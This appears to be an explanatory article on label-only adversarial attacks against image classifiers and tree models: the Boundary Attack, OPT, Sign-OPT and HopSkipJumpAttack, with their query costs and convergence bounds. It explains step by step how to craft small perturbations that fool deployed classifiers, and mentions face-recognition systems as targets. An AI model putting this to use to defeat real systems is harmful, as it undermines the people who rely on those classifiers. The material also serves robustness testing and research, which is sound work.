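# Estimating gradients from a classifier's labels near its decision boundary, and why it takes so many queries

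## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

In a label-only attack, the attacker tries to fool a machine-learning classifier but can only send it inputs and read back the predicted class. Papers also call these attacks "hard-label" or "decision-based". The aim is usually to find a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Many of these attacks estimate a gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest, from a long series of labels, which takes many queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call the number of queries a major obstacle to practical use.

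### Scores, labels and the boundary

An image classifier takes an image x as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a score F_k(x), often a probability, for every class k, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest score. Most experiments in this field use three sets of images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. ImageNet contains colour photographs in a thousand classes, usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

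A query is one input sent to the model and the answer returned. Someone with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. With score access, the user sees the model's probabilities or confidence scores. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines label-only access as seeing the predicted class but not the architecture, weights, scores or training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups scores and labels together under "query access" in its taxonomy of attacks, although the two are very different for estimating gradients.

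The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it using an original input x0 and a margin S(x), which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class f(x0). S is negative where the model still gives the original label, positive where it gives another, and zero on the boundary. Where S is smooth and its gradient is not zero, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and the unit vector in its direction is the boundary normal n. Finding n at a point on the boundary therefore means finding the direction of the gradient there, but a label-only user can see only whether S is positive, not its value.

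### The smallest change that alters the label

An adversarial example is an input close to x0 that the model assigns to another class. NIST traces the idea to Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that following gradients is an effective way to produce such examples for both neural networks and simpler models, but both groups needed white-box access.

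The attacker's task is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to f(x) ≠ f(x0)

This is the untargeted version, where any wrong class will do. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a class t beforehand and the condition becomes f(x) = t. Some papers instead fix a distance in advance and count the attack as successful if it finds such an x within that distance of the original input before the query budget runs out.

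Targeted attacks are much harder, as an experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows. For 5,000 images from each dataset, they chose a target class at random and changed every pixel value up or down by the same amount, trying 200 amounts. A second image determined the direction of each change. When the second image came from outside the target class, the attack reached the target for 21% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.5% of ImageNet images. When it came from the target class, these rates rose to 39% and 10%. Some of the gap between the datasets presumably comes from the number of classes, since only one of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes counts as the target.

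Closeness also depends on how distance is measured. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. One change can be smaller than another in l-infinity distance but larger in l2 distance. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 but an l2 distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

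### Why finite differences fail on labels

With white-box access, the attacker could compute the gradient of S and follow it. Zeroth-order optimisation is for people who can't: it minimises a function from its values, or from comparisons of values, without derivatives. Its basic tool is the two-point finite difference, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, date to the 1950s. Pick a direction u and a small step μ, query the function at two points, and compute

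[S(x + μu) − S(x)] / μ

This is approximately the slope of S along u. Multiplying u by this slope and averaging the results over many random directions u gives a vector that points roughly along the gradient. Another method measures the slope along each of the d coordinates in turn.

Estimating a gradient takes many queries even when the classifier returns confidence scores. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied finite differences to these scores, with two evaluations for each coordinate. An image of 299 by 299 by 3 has 268,203 coordinates, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. *ZOO* updated small batches of coordinates instead.

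With labels the method breaks down altogether. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give a toy classifier in two dimensions that makes this easy to see. It puts a point in class 1 if ‖x‖² ≥ 0.4 and in class 0 otherwise, so the boundary is a circle of radius about 0.632. Let the margin be S(x) = ‖x‖² − 0.4, and take steps of μ = 0.01 from two points inside the circle, one far from the boundary and one right next to it:

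| Starting point | Direction of step | Slope from the margin | Slope from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0) | right | 0.61 | 0 |
| (0.30, 0) | up | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0.63, 0) | right | 1.27 | 100 |
| (0.63, 0) | up | 0.01 | 0 |

At both points, the margin correctly shows that the way out of the circle is to the right. At (0.30, 0), the label gives no information about any direction, because both queries return class 0 and their difference is zero. The same is true at most points, because only about 2% of the square from −1 to 1 on each axis lies within 0.01 of the circle, and a step of 0.01 from anywhere else can't change the label.

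Next to the boundary the label does change, but the 100 in the table is just 1/μ, not a slope. Halving the step makes it 200, and cutting the step to 0.001 makes it 0, because the step no longer reaches the circle. Liu and colleagues note that finite differences normally improve as μ shrinks, until noise obscures the difference. With labels, a smaller step mostly reduces the chance of seeing any change.

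The third row is still useful because at (0.63, 0) a step to the right flips the label and a step to the left does not, which shows that the boundary is to the right. An attacker has to reach the boundary before using this kind of information.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017; published at ICLR 2018) introduced the first label-only attack that worked directly on large image classifiers. Earlier attackers could use labels to train a surrogate, a separate model they knew fully, and hope that an adversarial example for the surrogate would also fool the target. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet shown this to work from labels alone on complex natural images. Attackers could also move away from x0 in a random direction until the label changed, but this gave perturbations orders of magnitude larger than other attacks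 did.

Their Boundary Attack goes the other way. It begins far from x0 with an image that the model already gets wrong, and works back towards x0:

1. Find a starting image. For an untargeted attack, set every pixel value at random and try again if the model still returns f(x0). For a targeted attack, take any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Draw random noise and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from x0. Add it to the image, then project the result back onto the sphere around x0 that passes through the current image. The image has moved sideways, and its l2 distance from x0 is the same as before.
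3. Move a small fraction of the way towards x0.
4. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. If not, discard it and go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

The attack also adjusts its two step lengths as it runs. It tests some images after the sideways move alone. Where the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the step, about half of these should still have the wrong label. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long and the attack shortens it. If about half or more do, the attack lengthens it. It adjusts the step towards x0 similarly, and it has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

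On the toy classifier, let x0 be (0.3, 0) and start the attack at (0, −0.9), well outside the circle. The nearest point of the boundary is at about (0.632, 0). The walk moves around the outside of the circle towards this point, getting closer to x0 with each accepted move. In two dimensions there are only two ways to step sideways, so a random guess is right half the time, whereas an ImageNet image has 150,527 independent sideways directions.

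The method's main weakness is that labels never influence which direction the attack tries next. The attack uses them to decide whether to keep a move and, through the success rate, to set step lengths. A rejected move uses a query and leaves the image unchanged, and what it revealed about where the boundary lies doesn't guide the next proposal. Chen and colleagues, in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, name these rejections as one source of the inefficiency, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also blames the blind search. On one ImageNet classifier, the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge. Brendel and colleagues saw room for improvement and suggested choosing new proposals based on which earlier ones had succeeded or failed.

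### Who needs labels only

The obvious use for these gradient estimates is attacking a system that reveals only its decision, as a face-recognition system or voice assistant may. Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai did return confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack.

The other users are researchers who have full access to a model and want to know how robust it is, but can't get a usable gradient from it. Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, and its output is constant between them, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues used a label-only attack on gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. Using only labels loses little here, because a change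 in label marks the decision boundary for any type of model.

Some neural networks have misleading gradients. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, trains a network so that its probabilities end up extremely close to 0 or 1. The gradients that attacks rely on then vanish, and the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Pushing the probabilities to extremes made the networks look robust without moving the decision boundary, because it does not change which class has the highest probability. The Boundary Attack broke distilled networks with perturbations of broadly similar size to those it needed on ordinary ones, though on CIFAR-10 the squared distance roughly doubled. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend label-only attacks as a simple first test for any new defence.

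Watermarking researchers had already worked out most of this. A digital watermark is a hidden pattern in an image or a recording, and a watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. Someone who wants to remove the mark without spoiling the image must find the smallest change that flips the detector's output. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, showed that this is the same optimisation problem as the one above, and that the two research communities had worked on it in parallel without noticing. Watermarking researchers mostly assumed label-only access, since a detector seldom needs to return more than yes or no. According to Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree*, the watermarking literature from 1997 on already had all the ingredients of the later attacks: using binary search to reach the boundary, estimating the gradient at a point on it, and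 reducing the number of dimensions to search. They describe HopSkipJumpAttack as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which watermarking researchers published in 2006.

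## Measuring the distance to the boundary along a ray

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues turned the label-only attack into an ordinary minimisation problem. While the Boundary Attack searches for closer images by trial and error, their OPT attack searches for a direction from x0 in which the boundary is closer. It measures the distance to the boundary in one direction, estimates how that distance changes as the direction turns, and then turns the direction to shorten the distance.

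### The ray distance

A direction θ is a list of d numbers, one for each number in the input. The ray distance g(θ) is the distance from x0 to the first adversarial point in that direction:

untargeted: g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x0)

targeted: g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖) = t

Because the formula divides θ by its length, only the direction of θ matters. The attack minimises g over all directions. If θ* minimises g, the adversarial example is x0 + g(θ*)θ*/‖θ*‖. No adversarial example is closer to x0, so the new problem has the same solution as the original one.

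In the toy classifier with the circular boundary, the label gave no slope at x0 = (0.3, 0), but the ray distance from that point varies with direction. It is 0.33 to the right, 0.38 at 45 degrees, 0.56 straight up and 0.93 to the left. Turning the ray from 60 to 61 degrees lengthens it only from 0.4266 to 0.4300, and zeroth-order methods need small turns to produce small changes like this. The label is still a step function, but the distance at which the step occurs is usually a continuous function of the direction. Cheng and colleagues plotted g for a small neural network and for boosted trees in two dimensions, and it was continuous for both.

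The slope of g also contains the boundary normal n. Suppose θ has length 1 and turns by a small amount u at right angles to itself. The end of the ray then moves by g(θ)u sideways, plus whatever g gains or loses along θ. Since it has to stay on the boundary, its total movement along n must be zero, which gives

change in g ≈ −g(θ) (n·u) / (n·θ)

where n·u is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. On the toy classifier at 60 degrees, this comes to 0.192 per radian. If the ray meets the boundary at right angles, n·u is zero for every sideways turn and g is flat. The ray to the closest point on a smooth boundary always has this property.

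### Finding g from labels

The attacker can't compute g from a formula, but can find it by querying points along the ray. For the first measurement, the attacker moves outwards from x0 in coarse, equal steps until the label changes. The boundary must lie within the last step, and a binary search then locates it more precisely.

Later measurements are cheaper because the direction has barely changed and the previous distance v is a good guess:

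1. Query the point at distance v along the new ray.
2. If the label is still f(x0), increase the distance by 1% at a time until it changes. If the label is already wrong, decrease the distance by 1% at a time until f(x0) comes back.
3. The last two distances bracket the boundary. Query the midpoint and keep the half whose two ends have different labels. Repeat until the bracket is no wider than a tolerance ε.
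4. Return the outer end of the bracket, where the label is wrong.

One example is the turn from 60 to 61 degrees on the toy classifier, with v = 0.42663 and a tolerance of ε = 0.00001. The tolerance comes from *batch_attack.py*, a script that a co-author released.

| Query | Distance tested | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42663 | 0 | 0.42663 and an unknown distance |
| 2 | 0.43090 | 1 | 0.42663 and 0.43090 |
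| 3 | 0.42876 | 0 | 0.42876 and 0.43090 |
| 4 | 0.42983 | 0 | 0.42983 and 0.43090 |
| 5 | 0.43036 | 1 | 0.42983 and 0.43036 |
| 6 | 0.43010 | 1 | 0.42983 and 0.43010 |
| 11 | 0.43002 | 1 | 0.43001 and 0.43002 |

Queries 7 to 10 halve the bracket in the same way. The search takes 11 queries, two to bracket the boundary and nine to narrow the bracket. Without the guess, a binary search between 0 and 1 would have needed 17.

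Each midpoint query has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, and it halves the bracket. After k queries, a bracket of width w has shrunk to w/2^k. Reaching a tolerance ε therefore takes log₂(w/ε) queries, rounded up. Each extra binary digit of g requires one more query, and each extra decimal digit requires three or four.

### Where the construction breaks

Some rays never meet the target class. For these rays, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets g(θ) to infinity by convention. The released script stops and returns infinity once a targeted search passes a distance of 100. An infinite value has no usable slope, so the attack needs a starting direction that reaches the target class.

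The easiest way to get a ray that reaches the target class is to point it straight at an image of that class. The ray then enters the class at that image or before it. Yuan and colleagues tested rays that kept only the sign of each difference between the starting image and the target-class image. These rays usually missed the target-class image, so they were not guaranteed to reach the class.

A ray can also cross the boundary several times. Suppose the label is wrong between distances 1.0 and 1.2, correct again up to 2.0, and wrong beyond that. The ray distance is 1.0, but a binary search between 0 and 3 would first test 1.5, find the correct label, discard everything closer and end up at 2.0. The result is still an adversarial example, but twice as far away as necessary. *Sign-OPT* (2019) therefore restricts binary search to a small region and otherwise runs a fine-grained search first.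 The released script's first search tests 99 evenly spaced points and takes the nearest one with a wrong label, which can still miss a region narrower than the spacing. Its later searches follow a crossing near the previous distance, so they can miss a closer one.

The distance g is usually continuous, but it can jump when a ray crosses the boundary more than once. For example, if the ray turns until it no longer touches the region between 1.0 and 1.2, g jumps from about 1 to about 2. Ma and colleagues therefore describe g as locally continuous.

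Even where g is continuous, it can have many local minima, directions from which every small turn makes the distance longer, so the attack's result depends on the direction it starts from. Cheng and colleagues measure g along 100 random directions and start from the shortest, which helps but doesn't remove this dependence. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, ran Sign-OPT, a successor to OPT that minimises the same g, from about 400 random starts on one MNIST image. Its final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, while those of a white-box attack mostly fell between 1.41 and 1.47, so the label-only attack could do better or worse than the white-box attack depending on its start.

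Repeating the attack from many starts takes many queries. Xiao and colleagues got an average distance of 1.07 over 100 MNIST images from one start, with about 25,000 queries per image. A hundred starts reduced this to 0.91 but took 2.6 million queries. They reached the same 0.91 with about 252,000 queries by running 30 starts side by side, regularly dropping the worst, and replacing them with new directions similar to those that had done well.

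### Estimating the gradient of g

With a way to measure g, the attack can use the finite differences that failed on labels. It draws a random direction u, with each coordinate from a normal distribution, and computes

[g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β × u

where β is a small step, 0.005 in the experiments. A single estimate is very noisy, so Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them. They then move θ a short way against the average. They choose the length of the move by trying several lengths and measuring g for each, which takes further queries.

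With d = 150,528, a vector u of standard normal values has a length of about 388, so 0.005 times u would be longer than a θ of length 1. The released script avoids this by scaling both u and θ to length 1.

Using more directions per step reduces the distance but takes more queries. In a test on MNIST, one direction per step gave an average distance of 2.05 after about 9,800 queries, five gave 1.06 after 60,000, and twenty gave 1.01 after 126,000. Using 25 reduced the distance by only about 0.001 more and took another 20,000 queries. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of directions from one to five, but because the runs used different numbers of queries, they don't show which setting is best for a fixed number of queries.

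Each of the 20 directions needs its own search. For an ImageNet image with a ray distance of 3, a 1% bracket is 0.03 wide, and reducing it to 0.00001 takes 12 halvings. The bracket itself takes two queries, so each direction takes 14, and the number of queries for one gradient estimate, q, is 20 × 14 = 280. If the ImageNet experiments used the script's tolerance, a budget of 237,000 queries would allow fewer than 850 estimates, even without counting the queries used to choose step lengths.

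The attack can't save many queries by measuring g less precisely. On the toy classifier, turning the ray by 0.005 radians changes g by about 0.001, but the 1% bracket is 0.004 wide, so stopping the search there would hide the difference the estimate depends on. According to *RayS* (2020), the estimates also vary so much that the attack needs many steps. Sign-OPT replaces each search with a single label, which shows only whether g went up or down, and some other methods compare two directions without measuring either distance exactly.

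### The bound on the number of steps

Cheng and colleagues also proved a limit on how many steps the attack needs, which they described as the first convergence guarantee for a label-only attack. They extended a result by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny from functions with exact values to values with a small error.

The proof assumes that g is smooth in a specific sense: moving from θ to θ′ changes its gradient by at most L‖θ − θ′‖, for some constant L. The attack then needs at most on the order of d/δ² steps to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to δ². This holds if

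β ≤ δ/(dL) and ε is at most of order βδ²

The second condition is needed because each measured distance can be wrong by up to ε. The difference between two distances can then be wrong by up to 2ε, and dividing by β gives an error of up to 2ε/β in the slope. A smaller β magnifies the measurement error, so the searches must be more precise.

Combining the two conditions gives a tolerance of order δ³/(dL). Halving δ therefore adds only three queries to each search, though it quadruples the number of steps. Going from MNIST to ImageNet multiplies both d and the bound on the number of steps by 192, but adds only about eight queries to each search. Binary search adds many queries to every step, but the bound on total queries grows quickly with dimension mainly because the number of steps does.

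The experiments probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. For an ImageNet image with δ = 0.1 and L = 1, β would have to be below 0.0000007, over 7,000 times smaller than the 0.005 that Cheng and colleagues used. The tolerance would have to be around 0.000000007, well below the script's 0.00001. The theorem would cover β = 0.005 only if L were about 0.0001 or less, and nobody using labels alone knows L in advance.

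The bound guarantees that the attack reaches a direction where g is nearly flat, but this may be a local minimum where the distance to the boundary is still large. For a g that has kinks but a bounded slope, Cheng and colleagues give a weaker bound of order d²/δ³.

### Results on images in 2018

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with the Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They also ran C&W, a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, to show what was possible with full access to the network. All three attacks were untargeted and succeeded on every image.

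| Attack | Average queries | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| C&W (white-box) | none | 1.94 |

At both budgets, OPT's adversarial examples were about a fifth closer to the original images than the Boundary Attack's. A distance of 3.11, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, changes each by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. That change is hard to see, but the distance is still 60% greater than the white-box attack needed. OPT's median distance was only 2.07, so some difficult images pulled the mean up. Trying 480,000 random directions per image produced no adversarial example within 3.11 of any image.

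OPT's lead was less consistent elsewhere. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, OPT reached 1.01 with 126,000 queries, close to the white-box 0.99, while the Boundary Attack reached 1.11 with 143,000. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did better at around 141,000 queries, reaching 0.221 compared with OPT's 0.237.

These results are now dated, but researchers still use the formulation. Ma and colleagues write that methods based on g had attracted less research because they had not outperformed the methods that move along the boundary. Their own attack minimises g using surrogate models, and Xu and colleagues add accelerated optimisation.

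### Decision trees and the exact minimum

Cheng and colleagues also used OPT to attack two gradient-boosted tree models. One had 100 trees and classified MNIST digits, and the other had 255 trees and sorted examples from HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, into two classes. After about 30,000 queries, the average l2 distance was 0.55 on MNIST and 0.17 on HIGGS. The MNIST distance is about half of OPT's distance on the neural network, although the trees were nearly as accurate (98.1% against 99.5%). *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) used an l-infinity version of the attack on boosted trees and found changes that looked like imperceptible noise.

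Trees also allow a check that is rarely possible with large neural networks. An exact method, mixed-integer programming, can find the smallest change that alters a tree model's label, though it is slow. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) compared this exact minimum with the l-infinity distances that OPT found:

| Dataset | OPT | Exact minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.05 |
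| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 5.4 |
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 36 |

The exact averages for MNIST and HIGGS cover 50 examples instead of 500 because each example took so long to compute, so those two ratios are rough. The l-infinity version of OPT also minimises a smoothed penalty instead of the distance itself, because the largest single change is hard to minimise directly. This may account for part of the gap.

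Local minima are more likely to be the main cause. A tree model's boundary runs parallel to the axes and has corners like a staircase. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example with three trees. Moving along the boundary from one corner to another that is closer to x0 first increases the distance to x0, so a search that accepts only improvements stays at the first corner. In the paper's experiments on MNIST trees, Sign-OPT's l-infinity distances were on average 14 times the exact minimum. The paper's own attack, which needs full access to the model because it uses the structure of the trees, came within about twice the minimum.

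Better restarts help here too. When Xiao and colleagues added their method to OPT on the HIGGS trees, the average l2 distance fell from 0.169 to 0.103. Using 0.169 as the model's robustness would therefore overestimate it by at least 64%.

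## Estimating a direction from single labels near the boundary

OPT uses most of its queries to measure how much each small turn changes the ray distance. When the ray on the toy classifier turned from 60 to 61 degrees, the first of the 11 queries showed that the boundary was now further away, and the other ten measured how much further. Two attacks from 2019, HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT, estimate a gradient direction from many labels like that first one, with one query per random direction.

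### One query for the sign of a change

Suppose Sign-OPT has measured g(θ) and has to find out whether a small turn towards a random direction u would lengthen or shorten it. It queries the point

x0 + g(θ) (θ + βu) / ‖θ + βu‖

which lies on the new ray at the old distance. If the model still returns f(x0), the new ray hasn't reached the boundary yet, so g has grown and the attack records +1. If the label is wrong, the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so g has shrunk and the attack records −1. In a targeted attack, it records −1 only if the label is t.

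One iteration of *Sign-OPT* goes as follows:

1. Draw q random directions and query each one once. The experiments use q = 200.
2. Multiply each direction by its sign and average the results. This is the gradient estimate.
3. Move θ against the estimate, choosing the length of the move by trying several, as OPT does.
4. Measure g at the new θ with a binary search, and repeat.

OPT uses about 280 labels to test 20 directions for an ImageNet image. Sign-OPT could test 280 directions with the same number of labels, but it would not measure how much g changes along each one, so a direction that barely affects g would count as much as a steep one. This matters little when the directions are random because, as Ma and colleagues point out, they all come from the same distribution, so their cosines with the true gradient are fairly similar in size.

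The sign can be wrong if the new ray enters a narrow region of the wrong class and leaves it before distance g(θ). The attack then records an increase when g has actually fallen. The binary search also slightly overestimates g(θ), because it returns a point just beyond the boundary, so the attack records any increase smaller than that overshoot as a decrease.

*Sign-OPT* also tested single queries with ZO-SignSGD, a method designed for models that return scores. ZO-SignSGD keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient estimate, so all coordinates of the step have the same size. Running a binary search for every direction made it inefficient, and replacing each search with a single query reduced its query count. Sign-OPT still did better, because it keeps the sizes of the coordinates of u.

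### Fitting a plane to the signs

Each sign is also a constraint on the gradient. A +1 for direction u means that the gradient of g makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with u, and a −1 means more than 90 degrees. The average of the signed directions need not satisfy all of these constraints. A variant called SVM-OPT looks for the shortest vector z that does:

minimise ‖z‖² subject to s_i (z·u_i) ≥ 1 for every i

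where s_i is the sign for direction u_i. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points with a plane, solves the same problem. SVM-OPT needs no extra queries, only more computation.

In *Sign-OPT*, the two versions performed about equally well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. This is probably because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the directions had length 1 and were exactly perpendicular, the solution z would be the sum of the signed directions, which is Sign-OPT's estimate before scaling, and s_i (z·u_i) would equal 1 for every direction. For an ImageNet image, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0026. With 200 directions, the other 199 together change s_i (z·u_i) by only about 0.04, so the plain sum nearly solves the problem.

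Ma and colleagues reran SVM-OPT and Sign-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet images in 2025, and SVM-OPT did somewhat worse in long runs. In targeted attacks on a vision transformer, SVM-OPT's mean l2 distance after 20,000 queries was 10.3, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT.

### A bound that is weaker than the results

*Sign-OPT* proves that after T iterations with q directions each, the expected length of the gradient of g is at most of order

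√(d/T) + d/√q

The proof assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient has bounded length, and that the noise in the estimates has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. It also requires β to shrink in proportion to 1/(dT).

More iterations reduce only the √(d/T) term. The other term, d/√q, is over 10,000 for an ImageNet image with q = 200. For the bound to guarantee any fixed accuracy, T has to grow in proportion to d and q in proportion to d², so the total number of queries grows as d³. OPT's bound on the number of steps grows only as d. Sign-OPT's bound is therefore much worse than that of OPT, the attack it improved on, and can't explain why Sign-OPT works better in practice.

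Xu and colleagues later proved a different rate for Sign-OPT. If g is smooth and convex, the gap between the current distance and the shortest one shrinks in proportion to (ln T)/T, which goes to zero with a fixed q. But g depends only on the direction of θ, so it has the same value at θ and 2θ, and a convex function with that property has to be constant. The rate therefore describes an idealised problem. The faster 1/T² rate they prove for their own attack relies on the same assumption.

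### How many queries Sign-OPT saves

*Sign-OPT* reports needing 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. These are its l2 distances for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet images:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 209.63 | 83.85 | 23.19 |
| 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 |
| 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 1.21 |

The original table labels these as averages, but they look like medians. The accompanying text gives Sign-OPT's median as below 3.0 at 30,000 queries, and exactly half of the images were within 3.0 by then. The other attacks needed more than 200,000 queries to reach that distance, about seven times as many. The gap was wider in targeted attacks on MNIST, where Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match the average distance of the white-box C&W attack and the others needed over 120,000.

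The reduction in queries was smaller against Guessing Smart, a version of the Boundary Attack that favours smooth patterns of noise. On CIFAR-10, Guessing Smart reached 0.29 after 4,000 queries, close to Sign-OPT's 0.26. On ImageNet, Guessing Smart was ahead at 4,000 queries, with 16.69, but then improved little, reaching only 12.88 after 160,000. Guessing Smart was run without its surrogate model to keep the comparison fair.

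Sign-OPT's final distances on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were even shorter than C&W's, so C&W's distance is not a lower limit.

### HopSkipJumpAttack step by step

HopSkipJumpAttack came out a few months before Sign-OPT and estimates the boundary normal n directly. For an untargeted attack, it starts by mixing x0 with random noise and increasing the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it starts from an image of the target class. Chen and colleagues then repeat these steps, with t counting the iterations:

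1. Run a binary search along the line from the current image to x0. Stop when the bracket is d^(−3/2) times the length of the line, and keep the end with the wrong label. Call this point x_t.
2. Draw q = 100√t random directions u of length 1 and query x_t + δu for each. Record +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original one.
3. Subtract the average of these recorded values from each of them, multiply each result by its direction, and average. Scale the average to length 1. This is the estimate of n.
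4. Move from x_t along the estimate by ‖x_t − x0‖/√t and query the new point. If the model returns the original label, halve the move and try again.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new point.

The move in step 4 often takes the image further from x0, but it also takes it deeper into the wrong class, so the next binary search can pull it back towards x0 along a better line. On the toy classifier, the 60-degree ray ends 0.427 from x0. From there, a first move along the exact normal, followed by a search back towards x0, ends on the boundary at a distance of 0.391. The shortest possible distance is 0.332.

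In HopSkipJumpAttack, labels that come back as the original class count towards the estimate as much as the others, whereas the Boundary Attack discards them. The queries in step 2 don't depend on each other's answers, so an attacker can save time by sending them all at once, though the number of queries stays the same.

Chen and colleagues prove that the steps converge if the attack uses the exact n and moves by ‖x_t − x0‖ t^(−a) at iteration t, with a strictly between 1/2 and 1. The cosine of the angle between the ray and n then approaches 1, with a gap of at most order t^(a−1). In the limit, the ray meets the boundary at right angles, which happens at the closest point but also at other local minima of the distance. The theorem doesn't cover the attack as run, which uses a = 1/2 and estimates n from labels. In tests on CIFAR-10, a = 1/2 still worked better than moves of constant size or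 moves that shrank faster.

### Why the average points along the normal

On the toy classifier, for example, the 60-degree ray meets the circle at (0.513, 0.369), where the normal n points about 36 degrees above the horizontal. Four probes from that point go right, up, left and down. The first two land outside the circle and count as +1, and the other two land inside and count as −1. Multiplying each direction by its label turns left into right and down into up, so the average points up and to the right at 45 degrees, about 9 degrees from the normal.

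With random directions, symmetry does the work. Close enough to x_t, a smooth boundary is almost flat, so the label depends only on whether u points to the outer side, that is, on the sign of n·u. Split u into two parts:

u = (n·u) n + w

where w runs along the boundary. The mirror image (n·u) n − w is just as likely as u and gets the same label, so the two w parts cancel in the average. What remains is the part along n. Multiplied by its sign, it is always positive, so on average

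sign(n·u) u = ρ n, where ρ = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πd))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ρ is the average size of n·u. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) derives the same formula from rotational symmetry and uses it to recover a hidden direction in an attention model from yes-or-no answers.

The average signed direction points along the gradient, but its length ρ shrinks as the dimension d grows. It is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.014 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0021 for an ImageNet image. Each signed direction has length 1, so on ImageNet almost all of it is noise perpendicular to the gradient, and this noise cancels only over many labels. The estimate therefore improves with the number of labels q and worsens with d.

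### How far away to probe

The argument above needs a flat boundary. On a curved one, some probes near the edge between the two sides get the wrong sign, and more labels don't correct this because the error doesn't average out. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and n is at least

1 − (9/8) (L δ d / ‖∇S‖)²

where ∇S is the gradient of the margin and L limits how fast it changes.

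The factor d arises because most random directions in a high-dimensional space run nearly along the boundary. Curvature can flip a label only if u is close enough to the boundary's direction that |n·u| is below Lδ/(2‖∇S‖). Since |n·u| is typically around 1/√d, the share of labels that curvature can flip grows as δ√d, while the signal ρ that those flips can disturb shrinks as 1/√d. Their ratio grows as δd, so δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the bound the same.

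The bound is conservative. On a perfectly spherical boundary, the average still points exactly along n because the sphere is symmetric about n, but other boundary shapes can tilt the average away from n.

Probes can also be too small. The binary search stops up to D/d^(3/2) beyond the boundary, where D is the distance from x0 before the search, and a probe much smaller than this overshoot would rarely change the label. Chen and colleagues set δ = D/d. A typical probe then moves along n by δ/√d, which is also D/d^(3/2). The largest overshoot therefore equals one typical movement, so even in that case about 16% of the probes return the original label.

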